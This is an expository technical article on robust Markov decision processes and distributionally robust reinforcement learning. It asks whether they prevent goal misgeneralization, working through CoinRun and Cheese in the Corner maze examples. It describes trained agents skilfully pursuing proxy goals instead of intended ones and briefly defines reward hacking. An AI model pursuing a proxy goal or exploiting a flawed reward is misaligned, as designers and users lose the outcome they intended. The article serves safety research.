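# Robust Markov decision processes, distributionally robust reinforcement learning and goal misgeneralization

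## Robust Markov decision processes and goal misgeneralization

A robust Markov decision process (robust MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions by someone who does not know exactly how the world will respond. It contains many possible sets of rules for the world, where an ordinary MDP contains only one, and a plan is good only if it does well under the worst of them. In reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards, researchers use robust MDPs to train agents that keep working when the real environment differs somewhat from the simulator.

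Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained agent, in a situation unlike those it was trained in, remains skilful but pursues a goal that its designer did not want. The wrong goal is hard to notice during training because it leads to nearly the same behaviour as the right one.

Robust training could prevent goal misgeneralization, because it prepares an agent for change and goal misgeneralization appears when something changes. Whether it does depends on which rules are in the set of possible rules.

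### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a world that moves from state to state in steps. For a warehouse robot, the state might be its position and battery charge. At each step the robot picks an action, such as turning left, and the transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to each step, such as ten for delivering a parcel and zero for wandering. "Markov" means that the next state's probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

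A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later rewards counting for less. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes the expected return of a policy π under a transition rule P as

R(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where E is the average over chance, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor of at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of its face value.

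If the transition rule is known, dynamic programming finds the best policy. The value of a state is the best expected return from that state onward. The Bellman equation says that this value equals the immediate reward of the best action plus γ times the average value of the states that may come next. An algorithm can start from any guess of the values, recompute every value with this equation, and repeat. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

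### Planning for the worst model in a set

In practice the transition rule usually comes from limited data or from a simulator that simplifies the world. This estimate is the nominal model. A policy that is best for the nominal model may do badly under a slightly different one, and robust MDPs address this by surrounding the nominal model with an uncertainty set 𝒫, which contains every transition rule that the designer considers plausible. The problem is then

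maximize over π the minimum over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P).

This is the maximin return objective. It can be described as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an adversary, knowing that policy, picks whichever transition rule in the set gives the lowest return. The adversary is only a way of describing the minimum. In the standard form, it picks one rule for all time, and the reward function is fixed and known.

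The best policy may need memory. Grand-Clément gives an example with two possible models. In one, action 1 leads to a good state and action 2 to a bad state, and in the other it is the reverse. An agent without memory can do no better in the worst case than toss a coin at every visit. An agent with memory tosses a coin once, sees which state it reaches, and from then on always picks the right action. This advantage disappears if the set of possible models also contains every mixture of the two, because under an even mixture both actions have the same effect and the agent cannot learn which is better.

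Suppose that, in a one-step problem, an action leads to a state worth 10 with nominal probability 0.9 and a state worth 0 with nominal probability 0.1. Its nominal value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Suppose also that the uncertainty set contains every distribution within a total variation distance of 0.2 from the nominal one. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, which equals the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The adversary moves the maximum of 0.2 from the good state to the bad one, so the probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3, and the robust value is 7.

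The difference can change which action a planner chooses. Suppose a second action always leads to a state worth 8, and the designer allows no uncertainty about this. A nominal planner then chooses the first action (9 against 8), while a robust planner chooses the second (8 against 7).

Searching through all the distributions in the set would be slow for large problems. For total variation, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) gives a method that searches over a single number α instead. The method caps all successor values at α, averages them under the nominal distribution, and subtracts the radius times the gap between α and the lowest capped value. It then picks the α that makes the result largest. In the example, the result is 0.9α − 0.2α = 0.7α, and the largest allowed α, 10, again gives 7.

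The robust Bellman equation repeats this step at every state and action:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × [ minimum over p in 𝒫(s, a) of the average of V under p ]

Here Q(s, a) is the worst-case return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) over all actions, and 𝒫(s, a) is the set of allowed next-state distributions. The minimum is the only change from the ordinary equation. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) traces the study of robust MDPs to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. The modern theory starts with two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, which showed how to solve the problem with a robust version of dynamic programming.

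### Distances between distributions

When the uncertainty set consists of all distributions within a stated distance of the nominal one, researchers often call the approach distributionally robust reinforcement learning. The choice of distance measure matters as much as the radius. The table shows the size of the same shift as above, from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.3), under four common measures. Its last column concerns the support of the nominal distribution, which is the set of outcomes with nonzero probability.

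| Distance | How to compute it | Size of the shift | Can the adversary use outcomes outside the nominal support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Half the sum of absolute differences | 0.2 | Yes |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Average, under the new distribution, of the logarithm of new over nominal probability | About 0.15 | No |
| Chi-squared | Sum of squared differences, each divided by the nominal probability | About 0.44 | No |
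| Wasserstein | Probability moved, times the distance it travels between states | 0.2 times the distance between the two states | Yes, at a cost that grows with the distance |

Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared distances are infinite whenever the new distribution gives weight to an outcome that the nominal model rules out. A set built with either can make a rare event common, but it cannot introduce an event that has zero probability under the nominal model, however large its radius. Total variation and Wasserstein sets can introduce such events, but only among states that the designer included in the model.

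### Rectangular sets

The robust Bellman equation depends on the assumption that the adversary can choose the worst transition probabilities in one state independently of its choices in other states. An uncertainty set with this property is called rectangular, by analogy with a rectangle, where any horizontal coordinate can be paired with any vertical one. In an sa-rectangular set, the adversary chooses separately for each state-action pair. In an s-rectangular set, it chooses separately for each state, but the probabilities for different actions in the same state may depend on one another.

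Rectangularity makes dynamic programming work because it lets the adversary choose transition probabilities in each state independently of its choices in other states, just as the agent can choose its actions. For any fixed policy, the adversary then faces an MDP of its own, in which its actions are transition probabilities and its reward is the agent's loss. Ordinary dynamic programming solves this MDP state by state.

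An example adapted from Grand-Clément shows what goes wrong otherwise. The agent starts in one of two places with equal chance and makes one choice. The same unknown probability p applies in both places.

- In the first place, its best action pays 1 − p on average.
- In the second place, it can decline and get 0, or gamble and get 2p − 1 on average.

If the worst case is calculated separately for each place, p is 1 in the first and 0 in the second, so the resulting policy declines the gamble and has a worst-case return of 0. But no model in the set has both values of p at once. If the agent gambles half the time in the second place, its expected return is ½(1 − p) + ½ × ½(2p − 1), which is ¼ for every p. As p changes, losses in one place offset gains in the other. A rectangular set omits this link, which makes the resulting policy more cautious than necessary.

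Keeping such links also makes computation harder. For general sets, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) prove in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the two rectangular kinds are the only ones that dynamic programming can handle for all reward functions. Some other sets work if the reward does not depend on the next state, but each can then be replaced by a rectangular set without changing any policy's worst-case return. A designer who uses dynamic programming is therefore, in effect, planning for a rectangular set, even if the original set linked different situations.

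Within these limits, the theory has become much more practical. Ho and colleagues solve several common s-rectangular problems orders of magnitude faster than commercial software does, and often only a logarithmic factor slower than ordinary MDPs. For total variation sets, Chi and colleagues report that learning a robust policy requires at most about as many samples as the ordinary problem. With γ = 0.99 and a radius of 0.2, their formulas imply roughly a twentieth as many, ignoring constants and logarithms. For chi-squared sets, learning can be considerably harder than in the ordinary case. All of these samples come from the nominal model, and the learner reweights them to estimate outcomes under worse models.

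Continuous states, such as the position and speed of a drone, were an obstacle until recently. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) build the uncertainty set from a finite list of transition rules and let the adversary choose a separate mixture of them in each state. In an inventory problem, the list might cover low, normal and peak customer demand. The number of samples their method needs grows with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, which is the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. However, the designer writes the list, and the adversary can only choose mixtures of the rules on it.

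### Goal misgeneralization

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The best known involves CoinRun, a video game in which an agent rewarded for reaching a coin learned to run to the right-hand end of the course instead. Another experiment, Keys and Chests, shows that the failure can arise even when the intended and learned goals do not match perfectly in training. The agent moves through a maze collecting keys, each of which can open one chest, and earns a reward only for opening chests. The researchers trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was useful, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely gathered all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the surplus keys earned nothing and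 collecting them delayed its reward.

Opening chests is the intended goal here, meaning the reward function that the designer wants the agent to pursue. Collecting keys is a proxy goal, another reward function that calls for nearly the same behaviour in training but not everywhere. Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over to new situations, and there must be a proxy that favours similar behaviour to the intended goal in training but different behaviour later. Neither condition is hard to meet, but meeting both does not guarantee the failure. Whether it occurs depends largely on which goal is easier to learn, and a proxy is often easier because it relies on simpler features or offers more frequent rewards.

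It is not obvious what it means for a neural network to "pursue" a goal, and "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" gives a formal definition that avoids claims about the network's inner workings. The definition compares two explanations of the agent's behaviour in the new environment. The first is that the agent is trying to maximize some reward function, and the second is that it is a mechanism following fixed rules without any aim. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the agent earns little of the intended reward and the first explanation fits better on average. The result depends on which reward functions and mechanisms one considers likely beforehand, so borderline cases will remain arguable.

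Two other failures look similar to goal misgeneralization. In a capability failure, the agent also earns little reward, but because it can no longer do anything sensible and, for example, walks into walls or gets stuck. In reward hacking, the designer's reward function is wrong and the agent exploits the mistake. Scoring the agent's behaviour in the new situation with the training reward function usually distinguishes reward hacking from goal misgeneralization, because a reward hacker scores well, while an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly even though the reward function is correct.

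The distinction is less clear in practice, because a designer may never have checked whether the reward is right in unusual situations. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) assume that the reward remains reliable in situations where the two goals call for different behaviour. They acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly these situations, in which case more training on them would reinforce the wrong behaviour.

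### Levels and regret

To define exactly when a proxy goal diverges from the intended goal, Abdel Sadek and colleagues divide an environment into levels, each a fully specified version of the environment, such as one maze layout with all its objects in place. In some levels, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, so the rewards cannot reveal or discourage optimal pursuit of the proxy, however long training lasts. In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible return on the intended goal by more than a chosen amount C. Other policies may also be optimal for the proxy, and a given agent may happen to use one that serves the intended goal as well.

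This shortfall is an instance of regret. The regret of a policy in a level is the best return that any policy could get there minus the return that this policy gets:

regret(π, level) = best possible return in the level − return of π in the level

A policy's worst level can depend on whether performance is measured by return or regret. Suppose a policy gets 0.3 in a level where 1.0 is possible, and 0.2 in a level where 0.2 is the maximum. Its return is lower in the second level, but it already plays that level perfectly, so its regret there is 0, compared with 0.7 in the first. The minimax regret rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this rules out goal misgeneralization.

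Since a level is a complete model of a world, a collection of levels can serve as an uncertainty set. In the main analysis, the policy can observe which level it is in, whereas a policy in a standard robust MDP usually has to act without observing which model the adversary picked.

In both settings, the protection covers only the worlds in the set. If an uncertainty set has a 95% chance of containing the true transition rule, then a policy that is optimal for the set achieves at least its calculated worst-case return with at least 95% probability. Grand-Clément sets this result as an exercise. It gives no guarantee for worlds outside the set, and a larger radius does not help if it only adds worlds in which the proxy still leads to the intended goal. Which uncertainty sets contain worlds in which the proxy does not lead to the intended goal?

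## CoinRun: uncertain transitions when the coin is always at the end

In CoinRun, the intended goal is to reach the coin and the proxy goal is to reach the right-hand end of the level. The two goals require different behaviour only in levels where the coin is somewhere else. An uncertainty set that varies only the game's physics, such as gravity and friction, contains no such levels, however widely it varies them.

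### The experiment

CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which also ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. Each agent was a neural network that saw only the current screen and had no memory of earlier ones. Training lasted 200 million time steps and took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

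For the test, the researchers moved the coin to a random place the agents could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Agents from separate training runs behaved the same way.

An agent that ignores coins will still collect some by accident, so the researchers calculated how often an agent would collect a coin it could not see. Even the agents that had only encountered the coin at the end skipped it less often than this baseline implies, so the coin seems to have had some influence on them. The paper plots the skip rates but does not give the numbers. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the formal definition of goal misgeneralization requires low reward but does not say how low. This hardly matters for a single CoinRun level, which gives either 10 points or none.

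The training method also produces a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward from the current screen. Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

When the researchers put the coin in a random position in just 2% of the training levels, the agents skipped it far less often in the test, and larger shares helped further. An agent that missed every one of these moved coins would have lost only 0.2 of a possible 10 points per level on average, so even a weak incentive had a large effect. The next section describes maze experiments that measured more closely how large a share of such levels ordinary training needs.

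The original 100,000 levels varied in other ways, but the coin was always at the end, so none of them separated the two goals. The reward was correct throughout, which is why *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites the experiment as an example of a goal that misgeneralized even though the designers had specified it correctly.

### Making the physics uncertain

Suppose a designer trains a CoinRun agent with an uncertainty set because the real game may differ from the training version. Gravity may be stronger, the ground more slippery, or key presses may sometimes fail. Researchers usually have changes like these in mind. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal, 2025) tested agents in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with disturbances to its actions, observations and environment. *DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and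 colleagues, 2025) trained agents against the worst transition rule within a given Kullback–Leibler distance of the nominal one and left the reward function unchanged.

Such training can improve performance when the environment is disturbed. Cui and colleagues report average rewards under disturbance up to 9.8 times as high as those of the ordinary version of their algorithm. A CoinRun agent with similar training might learn to jump earlier in case gravity is strong, and to keep further from enemies in case it slips. It would then reach the end of the level under a wider range of conditions. But the coin would be there every time, so an agent heading for the end would collect it as reliably as an agent looking for the coin.

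### Why robust training cannot tell the two goals apart

This holds for any game and any uncertainty set that never separates the two goals. The following proof is the author's own derivation.

A transition consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. It is reachable if some policy has a nonzero chance of making it under at least one model in the uncertainty set 𝒫. Let r be the intended reward and r̂ the proxy reward, both of which may depend on the whole transition. Suppose r and r̂ are equal on every reachable transition.

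1. Take any policy π and any model P in 𝒫. Every course of play that has a nonzero probability consists of reachable transitions, so r and r̂ give the same reward at each step and the same discounted sum.
2. The expected return is the average of these sums. If R is the return under r and R̂ the return under r̂, then R(π, P) = R̂(π, P).
3. This is true of every model in the set, so the worst cases are equal too: the minimum over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) equals the minimum over P in 𝒫 of R̂(π, P).
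4. This is true of every policy, so the policies with the highest worst-case return are the same for both rewards.

Measuring regret instead of return makes no difference here, because the best possible return in each model is also the same under both rewards. Each policy's regret, the gap between that best return and its own, is therefore the same too.

In CoinRun, r gives 10 points for touching the coin, and r̂ gives 10 points for reaching the end of the level. If the coin is always at the end, the same transition produces both rewards, whatever the gravity, so robust training on r is the same task as robust training on r̂.

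The proxy may not match the intended reward so exactly. For example, an agent rewarded for every step to the right would collect reward long before it reached the coin. A second version of the argument covers this case by comparing policies under the intended reward alone. If two policies act identically in every state that they can reach under any model in the set, they have the same worst-case return, even if they would act differently elsewhere. A policy that looks for the coin and one that just runs right therefore score the same, as long as the coin stays at the end and both take the same path to it.

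The training objective therefore does not favour either policy, and the outcome depends on which is easier to learn. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the yellow gem 89% of the time, although nothing in training had favoured colour over shape. Robust training might change such a preference by accident, for example by altering which visual features a network learns first, but it would not do so reliably and could just as well strengthen the agent's preference for the proxy.

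### Rewards that agree only on average

The closest published result is about reward learning, in which an algorithm infers a reward function from data such as human demonstrations. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several common kinds of data cannot determine the reward of unreachable transitions, even with unlimited data. Its results concern a single known environment. With a set of environments, the undetermined rewards are those of transitions that no environment in the set can reach, so adding versions of the physics reduces this ambiguity only if they make new transitions reachable.

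Changes in physics do help with a different kind of ambiguity. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 point for either outcome, while another gives 11 points for A and −9 for B. Both average 1 point, so they have the same best policies. The second function's average becomes 3 if the probability of A rises to 0.6 and −1 if it falls to 0.4, while the first function's average stays at 1. The two reward functions therefore have different worst-case values over an uncertainty set that contains these probabilities.

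Skalse and colleagues prove that the difference can be arbitrarily large. For any change of dynamics and any chosen value, a second reward function exists that matches the first on average under the old dynamics but averages to the chosen value wherever the dynamics have changed. The proof in the previous section avoids this problem by requiring the rewards to agree on every reachable transition, not only on average. CoinRun meets this stricter condition when the coin is always at the end, so making its transitions uncertain does not help.

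### The coin's position is part of the starting state

The game fixes the coin's position when it sets up a level, before the agent first moves. Gravity and friction affect what happens afterwards, but they cannot move the coin.

Standard robust MDPs do not represent uncertainty about the set-up. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) assume a single known starting state for simplicity and note that their results extend to a random one. Satheesh and colleagues draw the starting state from a known distribution. In both cases, the uncertainty set contains only transition rules, and the distribution of starting states is the same for all of them.

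A designer can get around this by adding an artificial state before the game. Whatever the agent does there, it receives no reward and moves to a randomly chosen level. The nominal probability of each level is its frequency in training. Because choosing a level is now a transition, the designer can put an uncertainty set around these probabilities, which lets the adversary change how often each level appears. The framework of Abdel Sadek and colleagues allows this directly, since each level specifies a starting distribution as well as a transition rule.

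The uncertainty set can therefore include moved coins. Whether it does depends on the distance measure, because moved coins had exactly zero probability during training in the original experiment.

### Outcomes that never occur in training

Because Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared sets never admit outcomes with zero nominal probability, they exclude moved coins here. The formula for the worst case shows what this means for training. For a Kullback–Leibler set of radius δ, Cui and colleagues calculate the worst-case average value of the next state as

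the maximum over β ≥ 0 of [ −β × log( nominal average of exp(−V/β) ) − βδ ]

where V is the value of the next state and β is a number that the algorithm adjusts. The only average in this formula is the one under the nominal distribution. An outcome with zero nominal probability contributes nothing to it, so the agent's behaviour after that outcome has no effect on its score.

In a game with little randomness, an action may always lead to the same next state. The nominal distribution then has only one possible outcome, and a Kullback–Leibler set of any radius around it contains no other distribution. Robust training with such a set is identical to ordinary training unless the designer adds some noise to the nominal model.

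Reversing the two distributions in the Kullback–Leibler formula gives Burg entropy, which does let the adversary move some probability to outcomes that the nominal distribution excludes. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) explains that the amount depends only on the radius, not on how extreme the new outcomes are.

Total variation sets need more care because researchers define them in two ways. Lu and colleagues use the definition given earlier, which allows outcomes with zero nominal probability. They point out that earlier papers on learning with these sets used a definition that excludes such outcomes. A designer who wants protection against moved coins therefore has to check which definition an algorithm uses.

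A practical reason to exclude outcomes that are impossible in training is that they can prevent an agent from learning efficiently. Lu and colleagues study an agent that learns only by playing in the training environment, and they construct problems in which the states that matter in the worst case never appear there. No algorithm can learn these problems efficiently: the agent's total shortfall, compared with the best robust policy, grows in proportion to the number of episodes it plays. They call this the curse of support shift. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) avoids it by assuming that the worst case involves only outcomes that are possible in training. Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared sets satisfy this assumption automatically, while total variation sets need an additional condition.

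A suitable uncertainty set is not enough for CoinRun, because an agent that only plays levels with the coin at the end cannot find out what happens when it reaches a coin in the middle. The problem disappears if the designer has a simulator that can start the game from any state. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make a similar assumption, that the agent can train in distinguishing levels.

The usual additional condition for total variation is that the environment has failure states, which give no reward and which the agent can never leave. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) uses this condition for its total variation sets and notes that its other sets do not need it. Lu and colleagues use a somewhat weaker condition, that the best robust policy has a worst-case value of zero in at least one state.

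CoinRun has a natural failure state, since an agent that dies earns nothing. This makes the worst case easy to learn, but it also removes the benefit of including moved coins. A total variation set around every transition in the game would, in principle, contain models in which the coin jumps to another place. But no reward in CoinRun is negative, so killing the agent is the most damage the adversary can do. Moving the coin would not lower the return any further, so the agent's worst-case return does not depend on how it would respond if the coin did move.

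### How many moved coins each set allows

Suppose the designer puts the uncertainty set around the choice of level only, so the adversary can change how often each level appears but cannot kill the agent directly. The table shows how far the adversary can raise the total share of distinguishing levels, such as those with a moved coin, with a radius of 0.1 in every case.

| Share in training | Highest share, total variation | Highest share, Kullback–Leibler | Highest share, chi-squared |
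|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01% | 10.0% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 3.7% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 11.0% | 8.1% | 4.1% |
| 2% | 12.0% | 10.9% | 6.4% |

If p is the share in training and q the highest share that the adversary can reach, these figures solve the following equations:

- Total variation: q − p = 0.1
- Kullback–Leibler: q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = 0.1
- Chi-squared: (q − p)² / (p × (1 − p)) = 0.1

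The total variation figures use the definition that allows new outcomes, and the Kullback–Leibler figures use natural logarithms. The two distances other than total variation have the nominal probability in the denominator, as in *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Two groups of levels are enough for the calculation because multiplying the probabilities of all distinguishing levels by the same factor raises their total share with the smallest distance from the nominal distribution.

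The same radius allows different amounts of change under different distances, so the table does not show that total variation is better in general. Raising the share from 0.1% to 10% takes a radius of about 0.1 for total variation, 0.37 for Kullback–Leibler and 9.8 for chi-squared. A designer can choose a larger radius to compensate, but in the Hopper tests by Satheesh and colleagues, agents trained with a large fixed radius became too cautious and performed worse.

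Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared sets are most useful when distinguishing levels are present in training but very rare. If these levels make up 0.1% of training, the Kullback–Leibler adversary can raise their share to 3.7%, above the 2% that made a large difference in CoinRun. The comparison is only a rough guide, because Langosco and colleagues used ordinary training with a fixed share, while an adversary changes the share in response to the agent.

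The distributions in a Wasserstein set depend on how the designer measures the distance between levels. Suppose the distance is how far the coin has moved, as a fraction of the length of the course, and everything else in the level stays the same. Even if the coin never moved in training, a radius of 0.1 lets the adversary move it by half the course in 20% of levels, or by a tenth of the course in all of them. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that once the radius is as large as the greatest distance between any two outcomes, the set contains every distribution that puts all its probability on a single outcome. In this example, such a set would include a world in which every coin lies at the start. Small movements use little of the radius but may be of little use for training, because a coin slightly to the left of the wall may still lie in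 the path of an agent running right.

### The adversary may choose other levels

The figures in the table are upper limits. The adversary searches for levels with a low return, and a level can have a low return for reasons unrelated to the coin's position.

Suppose one policy collects the coin wherever it is, and another runs to the end and collects the coin only if it is there. Both always succeed at what they attempt, except in levels that are impossible for any agent. Suppose also that 0.1% of training levels have a moved coin, and that the uncertainty set contains every level distribution within a total variation distance of 0.1. The table gives the policies' average scores, ignoring the discount factor.

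| Training levels | Measure | Policy that seeks the coin | Policy that runs to the end | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No impossible levels | Average score | 10.00 | 9.99 | 0.01 |
| No impossible levels | Worst-case score | 10.00 | 8.99 | 1.01 |
| 1% impossible levels | Average score | 9.90 | 9.89 | 0.01 |
| 1% impossible levels | Worst-case score | 8.90 | 8.89 | 0.01 |

If every level can be completed, considering the worst case makes the difference between the policies about a hundred times as large. The adversary can lower the expected reward of the policy that runs to the end by adding levels with moved coins, but not that of the policy that seeks the coin. If some levels cannot be completed, the adversary can lower both policies' expected reward equally by adding more of those levels, so robust training favors the coin-seeking policy no more than ordinary training does.

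Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that worst-case return can allow goal misgeneralization when even the best policy earns little in some levels. Regret does not have this weakness, because every policy has zero regret in an impossible level, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing it.

### Changes in physics that do separate the goals

The proof that robust training cannot distinguish the goals assumes that the goals agree under every model in the uncertainty set. Some changes in physics violate this assumption even though the coin stays at the end of the level.

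Suppose the coin lies just before the wall and the agent has to pass it to reach the wall. Under normal physics, an agent that reaches the wall also collects the coin. Now suppose the transition rule changes so that a strong wind keeps the agent from reaching the wall but not the coin. Every policy then gets zero reward for touching the wall. Standing still at the start of the level is as good as any other behavior for the proxy goal, but the intended goal still requires the agent to fetch the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this a distinguishing level, and including it in training can penalize a policy that has learned only to go to the wall.

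An ordinary uncertainty set is unlikely to contain such a rule by chance. Suppose each step towards the wall fails with a nominal probability of 5%. A Kullback–Leibler set with a radius of 0.1 lets the adversary raise this to about 17%, which slows the agent but does not stop it. Blocking the wall completely would take a radius of about 3. If the steps never fail in the nominal model, no radius is large enough. A designer could instead include the wind in a list of possible transition rules, like the list that Li, Hu and colleagues use for continuous states. To do so, the designer would first have to suspect that the agent might be pursuing the wall.

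Langosco and colleagues tested a related change after training. They replaced the wall at the end with one that the agent could walk through, to find out whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply running right. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, which suggests that it had learned to value the wall. But the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The change in dynamics distinguished two proxies that had looked the same in training. It also showed how hard it is to guess the relevant change in advance, because a training set designed to discourage heading for the wall might have had little effect on an agent that was running right.

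### More skill with the wrong goal

Training an agent to be robust to changes in physics may even make matters worse if it has learned a proxy. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because an agent that has lost its skills can cause accidents, while one that is still skilful can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

CoinRun cannot show this harm, because an agent that skips the coin scores zero, the same as one that falls into a pit. But suppose that reaching the end without the coin carried a 5-point penalty, and that the agent always skipped a moved coin. If it reached the end in 60% of levels under difficult physics, it would lose an average of 3 points per level. If robust training raised that rate to 95%, it would lose 4.75 points. The same improvement would help an agent that looked for the coin.

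It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Cui and colleagues and Satheesh and colleagues report gains in return under disturbed conditions, but an agent can achieve these gains with either goal if the two goals never require different behavior in the test.

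## Mazes with cheese in the corner: average return, worst-case return and regret

In CoinRun, agents learned to look for the coin when researchers moved it in 2% of the training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied how rare such levels can be before an agent learns the proxy instead, and whether a different training objective can compensate. They compared average return with minimax regret, in theory and in three kinds of computer-generated maze, and also examined worst-case return as an alternative.

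Minimax regret has the strongest guarantee of the three objectives, and training methods based on it usually did best. When they didn't, it was mainly because they have to estimate regret, which is hardest when the agent already pursues the proxy.

### The maze

In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse moves through a 13-by-13 maze with randomly placed walls. It earns 1 point for reaching a piece of cheese. The episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or after 128 steps. With a discount factor of 0.999, reaching the cheese on step d gives a return of 0.999^(d−1), so shorter routes are slightly better. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner.

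When the cheese lies in that corner, the shortest route to the cheese is also the shortest route to the corner, so the level does not distinguish the two goals. A level is distinguishing when the cheese lies elsewhere and the mouse can reach it. Walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 18% of levels with the cheese in the corner and 7% of levels with the cheese in a random place. The rate is higher for the corner because a corner is easier to block.

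Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment. The danger is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. The designer need not know what the proxy is or which levels are distinguishing.

Suppose 89.9% of the training levels are solvable and have the cheese in the corner, 0.1% are solvable and have it elsewhere, and 10% are unsolvable. If we ignore the discount factor, three simple policies would score as follows.

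| Measure | Seeks the cheese | Goes to the corner | Stands still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return in training | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0 |
| Lowest return in any level | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest return in any solvable level | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest regret in any level | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Average return barely distinguishes the first two policies. Worst-case return cannot distinguish any of them unless the designer removes the unsolvable levels. Regret distinguishes the cheese-seeking policy from the other two even when those levels are included.

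### Average return

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy to get the highest average return over the training levels. No training run finds the exact maximum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider every policy whose average return is within a small error ε of it. Their Theorem 1 applies to goals whose returns lie between 0 and 1. If α is at most ε, at least one of these policies is optimal for the proxy after training but falls short of the best intended return by more than βC, where C is the minimum shortfall that defines a distinguishing level.

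The proof constructs such a policy:

1. In each distinguishing level, the policy behaves in a way that is optimal for the proxy and loses more than C on the intended goal. Such behaviour exists by the definition of a distinguishing level.
2. In all other levels, it also behaves optimally for the proxy, which there means that it behaves optimally for the intended goal too.
3. In training, it loses at most 1 point in a share α of the levels and nothing in the rest. Its average loss is at most α, and so at most ε.
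4. After training, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels, so its average loss is more than βC.

If α and ε are both 0.01, β is 1 and C is 0.9, this policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.9 afterwards.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists, not that training will find it.

The weakness of average return comes more from the tolerance for error than from the averaging itself. A policy's shortfall in average return is the sum, over all training levels, of each level's probability times the policy's regret there. If no shortfall were allowed, the regret would have to be zero in every level that occurs in training, however rarely. When a shortfall of ε is allowed, regret can be as high as ε/p in a level of probability p. For ε = 0.01 and p = 0.001 this limit is 10, which is no restriction because regret here cannot exceed 1.

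### Worst-case return

Maximin return, the usual objective in robust MDPs, looks like a remedy because it does not depend on how often a level occurs. A policy that always goes to the corner earns nothing when the cheese is elsewhere, so a single such level makes its worst-case return zero.

If the set of levels contains even one where the cheese is walled off, every policy has a worst-case return of zero, because the maze has no negative rewards. Every policy is then maximin-optimal, including one that goes to the corner and one that stands still.

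Theorem 4 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues generalizes this. Each level has a best possible return, and v is the lowest of these. By the theorem, some maximin-optimal policy earns, in each level it encounters after training, only the smallest achievable return that is at least v. Earning more would not improve the policy's worst case, so the objective does not reward it. The theorem establishes that the policy's return is low but not which goal it pursues, and such a policy might pursue the proxy or do nothing useful.

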